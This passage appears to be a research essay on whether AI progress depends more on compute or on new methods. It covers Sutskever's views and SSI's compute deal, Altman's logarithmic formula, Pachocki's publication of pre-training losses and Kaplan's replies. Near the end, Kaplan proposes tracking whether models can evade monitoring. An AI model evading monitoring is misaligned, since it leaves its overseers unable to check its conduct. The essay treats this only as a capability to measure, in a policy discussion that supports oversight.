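Sutskever set out his current view in a second interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (November 2025). He divided recent AI history into an age of research from 2012 to 2020 and an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, give or take a few years. In the first, people tried many things to see what would happen. Then the scaling laws and GPT-3 gave companies a recipe in which more compute and data reliably produced a better model. Companies liked it because it was a low-risk way to invest, whereas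 nobody can promise what a research team will find. Everyone started doing the same thing, he said, and AI ended up with more companies than ideas. He said AI was now returning to an age of research, "just with big computers".

He gave two independent reasons for this. One was the limit on data, which he had also cited in 2024. The other was that compute was already so large that adding more would bring too little. He said a model with 100 times the scale would certainly be different, but he didn't believe it would transform everything. A second internet would remove the limit on data, but if his second argument is right, it would not help much.

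The scaling laws can't settle the second argument. Under Kaplan and colleagues' law, 100 times the compute lowers a model's loss by about 21%. Under Pearce and Song's exponents, it removes 51% to 56% of the avoidable loss. Whether that would transform a model's abilities depends on how loss relates to ability. Sutskever called that link complicated in 2023 and offered no measurement of it in 2025. His claim can be tested around autumn 2028, when training compute will reach 100 times its level at the time of the interview if it keeps growing at the fivefold yearly rate that Epoch AI estimates.

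Sutskever acknowledged that companies had found something else to scale. From what he had read on Twitter, they were spending more compute on reinforcement learning than on pre-training. A model may take thousands of steps before it gets a score, so each attempt uses a lot of compute and teaches it relatively little. Sutskever preferred not to call this use of reinforcement learning scaling, and asked whether it was the most productive use of the compute. One improvement would be a value function, which estimates partway through a task how well it is going, much as a chess player who loses a piece knows before the game ends that something went wrong. But he thought that a model could learn the same things without a value function, only more slowly. In terms of the scaling laws, a value function saves compute, and he was looking for something more fundamental.

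Sutskever said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", and he considered this fundamental. He described a model that fixes a bug and introduces a second one, then fixes the second and brings back the first. Such models still do very well on hard tests, and he suggested this may be because companies design their reinforcement learning with those tests in mind. He compared a model to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. A second student who practises for 100 hours and also does well, he said, is likely to have the better career.

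People might learn faster because evolution has prepared them. Sutskever accepted this for sight and movement, which mattered to our ancestors for many millions of years. He thought it an unlikely explanation for mathematics and programming, which are too recent, and inferred that people have a better way of learning. But evolution could also have produced a good general learner, and it doesn't follow that researchers could copy one with little compute. Sutskever also raised the possibility that human neurons do more computing than people think. If so, part of the human advantage may come from compute. He said he had opinions about the missing principle, but that circumstances made it hard to discuss them in detail.

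This emphasis on generalisation is the clearest change from 2023, when he named reliability as the most likely reason AI might disappoint but expected better models and special training to improve reasoning. By 2025 he thought the missing piece was a principle of learning that nobody had yet put into a model.

### How much compute does research need?

Sutskever argued that a laboratory can discover a major idea without having the most compute. AlexNet used two graphics chips. The experiments in the transformer paper used 8 to 64 chips from 2017, which he estimated were equivalent to about two of today's. "AI and Compute" had likewise listed important results that needed little compute. He agreed that more compute helps a company build the best system, especially when its rivals use the same methods.

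Patel objected that the transformer won acceptance gradually, as people tested it with more and more compute. He asked how SSI, if it had 50 ideas, would know which was the next transformer without the chips that other companies have. Sutskever agreed about the history. He didn't explain how he would choose among the ideas, but argued that SSI had more compute for research than people assumed. It had raised $3 billion. Other companies had raised much more, but they spent a lot of it on running models for customers, on engineers and sales staff, and on product features.

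Patel replied that OpenAI was reportedly spending $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone, more than SSI had raised in total. Sutskever answered that what matters is how a company uses its compute, and that larger companies divide theirs among many projects. That division reduces SSI's disadvantage but doesn't eliminate it, because a company that split $5 billion equally among five projects would still spend $1 billion a year on each, a third of all the money SSI had raised.

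The scaling experiments partly support each of them. Gundlach and colleagues saw the transformer's advantage over LSTMs in models with fewer than 30 million parameters, so a small laboratory could have spotted it. But the fill-in-the-blank prompts that helped GPT-3 made the smallest model in the same study worse, and a laboratory with only small models would have dropped the idea. Sutskever's approach is therefore safer for ideas whose benefits appear in small models, but he can't know beforehand which ideas those are.

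### SSI's bet on more compute

On 27 July 2026, SSI and the chipmaker Nvidia announced a partnership that would increase SSI's compute about tenfold. Nvidia also invested in SSI after getting rare access to its research (NVIDIA, 2026). "We have research that is worthy of scaling up," Sutskever said in the announcement. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) puts the investment at about $5 billion and SSI's total funding at $7 billion. At least one of these figures must be rough, since SSI had already raised $3 billion.

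The deal is consistent with what Sutskever told Patel eight months earlier, that a laboratory needs moderate compute to find an idea and much more to build the best system with it. It also partly supports Patel's objection, because SSI now needs large computers to find out how good its research is. Nvidia's investment is only modest evidence that the research works, because Nvidia sells the chips that SSI will use, and Globes wrote that SSI would probably repay the investment by buying them.

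Outsiders can't yet judge SSI's research. In late August 2026, Globes reported that Gavin Baker, whose fund had invested in SSI, expected the company's first language model within days. Unnamed experts speculated that the model could update its parameters as it read, and so keep what it learned. That would fit the system Sutskever has said he wants, which would start out like a very bright 15-year-old and learn each job by doing it. But there was no public report of a release by early December. FutureSearch had estimated in August that SSI had an 8% chance of publicly releasing or announcing anything in 2026.

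In November 2025 Sutskever said that current methods would "go some distance and then peter out". He expected them to keep improving and said companies might earn enormous revenue from them, but he did not think they would produce a system that learns as well as a person. He expected such a system in 5 to 20 years.

ARC-AGI-3 is a relevant test because it puts a model in unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, so it must work out the rules and the goal. When the ARC Prize Foundation introduced the test in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), people could solve every environment and leading models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Mowshowitz reported in *Fable 5.2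 is the New Bazooka* (2026) that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup.

Current methods did not stall in the year after the forecast, even on a test of the kind of ability Sutskever thought they lacked. But he had given no date for the stall, so he could still be right about later years. High scores also don't prove that models now learn as efficiently as people. Companies had eight months to prepare for this kind of task, and Sutskever had warned that they train with tests in mind.

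The results are weak evidence for or against his doubt about a hundredfold increase in scale. At fivefold growth a year, training compute would have risen only about threefold between March and November. The results also do not show whether compute or ideas made the difference, because companies can change chips, training tasks and methods between models, and a test score reflects all of these.

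## What have OpenAI's leaders and the departed authors said since 2023?

While Sutskever was building a small laboratory, OpenAI's leaders kept buying compute, and much of what they have said since 2023 defends that spending. They have a financial reason to defend it, because OpenAI needs money for its data centres from investors and cloud companies, who are more likely to pay if they believe that compute produces better AI. The researchers who left for Anthropic have a similar reason, since they also have a company to finance.

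### Altman's logarithm

By April 2023 Altman had suggested that larger language models were reaching their limits, but in September 2024 he sounded more confident about scale. He wrote in his essay *The Intelligence Age* that deep learning "got predictably better with scale, and we dedicated increasing resources to it". Glenn Lockwood, who writes about supercomputing, took this to mean that leading models would keep needing bigger and more expensive supercomputers.

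Altman wrote in his essay *Three Observations*, published on 9 February 2025, that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it", as quoted by PC Gamer. He chiefly meant compute and data.

A logarithm rises by the same amount each time its input grows by the same factor. Suppose a model's score rises by one point each time its budget grows tenfold, so that it scores 8 points at $100 million, 9 at $1 billion and 10 at $10 billion. The ninth point costs an extra $900 million and the tenth an extra $9 billion. A hundredfold increase, which Sutskever doubted would transform AI, adds two points.

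So the formula by itself is a poor argument for spending more. Altman's argument rests on another of the three observations, quoted on the website AI for Less Suffering, that the economic value of steady gains in intelligence is "super-exponential in nature". He therefore saw no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon. His claim about value is an economic forecast that can't be tested with scaling laws. In the example, the tenth point is worth buying if it brings in more than ten times as much as the ninth.

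Altman's formula also has no term for ideas. Later that year, Ho and colleagues fitted an equation with the same logarithmic form plus a term for better methods. By their central estimates, ten times the compute has about the same effect as 16 months of progress in methods.

Ideas do play a part in Altman's remaining observation, that the price of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months. His example, as the programmer Simon Willison quotes it, was a 150-fold fall in the price per token between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. That is about 55-fold a year over roughly 15 months, much faster than the tenfold rate he gave. Cheaper chips and thinner profit margins also lower prices, so the fall doesn't measure better methods alone.

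### o1 and GPT-4.5

By the time Altman wrote this, OpenAI had found another way to improve its models with more compute. In September 2024 it announced o1, its first reasoning model, which it had trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI reported that accuracy rose with more of this training and with more compute used while answering. The new idea was the training method, and without it extra thinking time would have helped much less.

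Figures from both companies indicate how much the method added. As Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports, Kaplan set the pre-training losses of several OpenAI models beside their scores on Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's capability index:

| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |
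| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same loss, so better pre-training can't explain why o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 was OpenAI's attempt to improve a model mainly by scaling up pre-training. It had the lowest loss of the four but scored only 10 points higher than GPT-4o.

The smaller gain probably cost more to train. Epoch AI assumed that the reasoning stage of the early o-series models took between 1% and 30% of the compute used for their base models. It estimated that GPT-4.5 trained on 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Those figures imply a training cost of about $130 million to $1.2 billion. But training costs exclude the extra compute o3 uses on each question, so its advantage is smaller than this comparison suggests.

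GPT-5, OpenAI's next flagship model, used less compute in its final training run than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI thought GPT-5 had probably taken more compute to develop in total, once experiments were included. It thought market pressure had kept OpenAI from spending longer on a bigger final run, and it expected training compute to rise again with GPT-6, once OpenAI had worked out how to scale up the later stages of training.

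### Pachocki's case for pre-training

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued on 22 November 2026 that pre-training still mattered most. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) wrote that most other methods are ways of "harnessing" the intelligence that comes from pre-training. He published the pre-training losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 and proposed that companies use pre-training loss to agree on limits to AI development.

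OpenAI measured each model's loss on text from the company's codebase that it had kept out of training. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and a later model began producing groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76. At these losses, the models typically assigned the correct next token probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47%, respectively. Pachocki expected further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70.

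*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. At the later rate, it would take five to six months to fall from 0.76 to 0.69.

Slow progress in pre-training from 2023 to late 2025 gives some support to Sutskever's statement in November 2024 that the results of scaling up pre-training had plateaued. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on Mowshowitz's blog Don't Worry About the Vase, concludes that OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from the later stages of training and the move to reasoning models, apart from GPT-4.5's larger size. Pre-training then improved sharply from GPT-5.3 onwards. Raschka (2026) writes in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*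 that the data support what he had said all along, that pre-training had merely become the dull part of the work while reinforcement learning got the attention.

The philosopher Toby Ord raised the possibility that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact, and OpenAI acknowledged that its set of held-out text was small. OpenAI also changed how it split text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz notes a concern that the figures may not correct for this. He doubts that the acceleration itself is an artefact.

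Even if the acceleration is real, the curve doesn't show whether it came from compute or ideas. A year at the new rate would take the loss from about 0.90 to 0.74. Under the 2020 power law, that would need about 45 times as much effective compute. Epoch AI estimates that physical compute grows fivefold a year, so better methods and data would have to supply the remaining factor of nine. But Pearce and Song's exponents apply only to the loss above a floor. If the floor for OpenAI's code were 0.3, the same fall would need only five to seven times as much compute, and larger training runs could account for nearly all of it. OpenAI's floor is unknown, and researchers fitted both laws to ordinary text. Raschka asked for a chart of the same losses against training compute, which would help most.

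Pachocki forecast new ideas, writing that an avalanche of fundamental advances in pre-training could conceivably come as soon as 2027. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, adds that Pachocki expected AI to contribute to them. His defense of pre-training is therefore different from saying that a laboratory only needs more chips. Pachocki is closer to Sutskever than the dispute over a plateau suggests, since both expect important new methods. But Pachocki expects them within pre-training, which Sutskever said would end.

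Pachocki acknowledged that publishing the numbers gave competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position. But it also advertised rapid progress at a company that needs to raise a great deal of money. Altman called the post the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while and said he hoped the field would agree on common limits.

### Where the compute goes

In 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development and $1.8 billion on running models for users. Epoch AI estimated that only about $500 million, or 10% of the research and development figure, went to the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, basic research, generating training data and other development work.

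The 10% is approximate. Epoch AI took the totals from press reports on documents that OpenAI had shown investors in September 2024, so the figures for the last quarter were projections. The documents listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years and counted $2 billion. It estimated the cost of each final run separately. Even if the final runs had cost twice as much as Epoch AI thought, 80% of the money would have gone elsewhere.

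Experiments make compute an input to ideas. A researcher who thinks of a better training method has to train models with and without it to find out whether it works, often at several sizes, because some methods help only large models. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, said that a company needs to be sure it has the right algorithm before it commits to a large run, in a remark quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

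A simple formula shows how people and chips limit each other. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

pace of progress in methods ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Under the model's assumed exponents, doubling research compute alone raises the pace of progress by 37%, doubling labour alone raises it by 46%, and doubling both doubles it. Ten times the compute with the same staff makes progress about 2.8 times as fast. In this model, a laboratory with few chips finds ideas more slowly even if its researchers are just as good. It can catch up more cheaply by copying, because once it learns which experiments worked elsewhere, it doesn't have to pay for the ones that failed.

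OpenAI committed to about $50 billion of compute for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. Altman still said that the company had "badly undershot" on compute because he "got psyched out by the financial markets", Podcast Alpha reported in *Sam Altman Admits OpenAI Undershot Compute* in July 2026. OpenAI had closed its video product Sora, which he thought would have been very successful, to free compute for coding. That closure is better evidence of a shortage than a speech about the value of chips. Altman's remark about undershooting also prepares investors for higher spending.

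But a company can be short of compute because it has many customers, and buying more is then weak evidence of how it thinks AI improves. In an interview with the investment firm a16z in late 2025, Altman said that OpenAI's planned data centres were meant to support both its service and its research. In August 2026, Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer, argued in *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* (Friar, 2026) that better technology improves the company's finances, and better finances pay for the next advance. She called this cycle OpenAI's "compounding advantage" and included efficiency in it. OpenAI had designed its own chip for running models, and she expected cheaper AI to increase total use. In her account, a method that saves compute doesn't reduce the need for data centres, a conclusion that suits OpenAI because it is building them.

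### The authors who left for Anthropic

Dario Amodei, Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, who had worked on OpenAI's early studies of compute and scaling, left and helped found Anthropic in 2021, where Amodei became chief executive. Kaplan was still stressing scale in June 2025, in a talk for the start-up investor Y Combinator called *Scaling and the Road to Human-Level AI*. According to a published summary, his core message was that AI improves predictably with more compute and data, in reinforcement learning as well as pre-training, and that its progress has come from this systematic approach and not just from clever researchers.

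On 4 December 2026, replying to Pachocki, Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had each used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, less than a fifth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. But Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

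Both statements can be true because the first is about the compute that trains a model and the second includes the compute used to discover how to train it. Suppose a laboratory keeps its staff and the size of its final training runs constant for a year but uses four times as much compute for experiments. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's total compute spending is growing at about that rate. By Greenblatt's formula, the laboratory's methods would improve 1.87 times as fast. If they had been cutting the compute needed for a given ability sixfold a year, they would now cut it about 28-fold. Because the final training runs were the same size, anyone comparing the finished models would attribute the whole gain to algorithms, even though the extra compute for experiments had caused the speed-up.

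Tadepalli finds something similar in estimates of Anthropic's actual progress. METR had attributed 80% of the recent acceleration in the company's research to help from AI. He argues that a company whose researchers were getting more done would also have bought more compute for their experiments, and that accounting for this lowers AI's share below half.

Kaplan's figure of 10²⁶ includes reinforcement learning, as a LessWrong user noted in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), citing a clarification by McCandlish. But McCandlish's statement covered only "most" of the year's models, and another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the largest ones, Mythos and Fable, could have used more compute. If they did, compute may have contributed more to Anthropic's best models than to its typical ones.

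Anthropic also has a commercial reason to stress methods. Epoch AI judged that Anthropic almost certainly had far less compute than OpenAI in 2025, and a company with fewer chips looks like a better investment if algorithms matter more. Kaplan's emphasis on compute for research also helps Anthropic, because the company is buying more compute.

The two companies' disagreement affects how AI could be slowed down. Kaplan supported sharing data on loss but opposed using loss as the only limit. A cap set between the losses of GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 would have blocked GPT-4.5, allowed the more capable o3, and given companies a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning. He wanted to track capabilities after all stages of training, whether models could evade monitoring, and how much AI was speeding up AI research. Under Amodei's proposal, as Faisal describes it, companies that trained a model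 that advanced the frontier would wait a set number of days before using it for AI research. That would slow the search for ideas without limiting how many chips a company could own.
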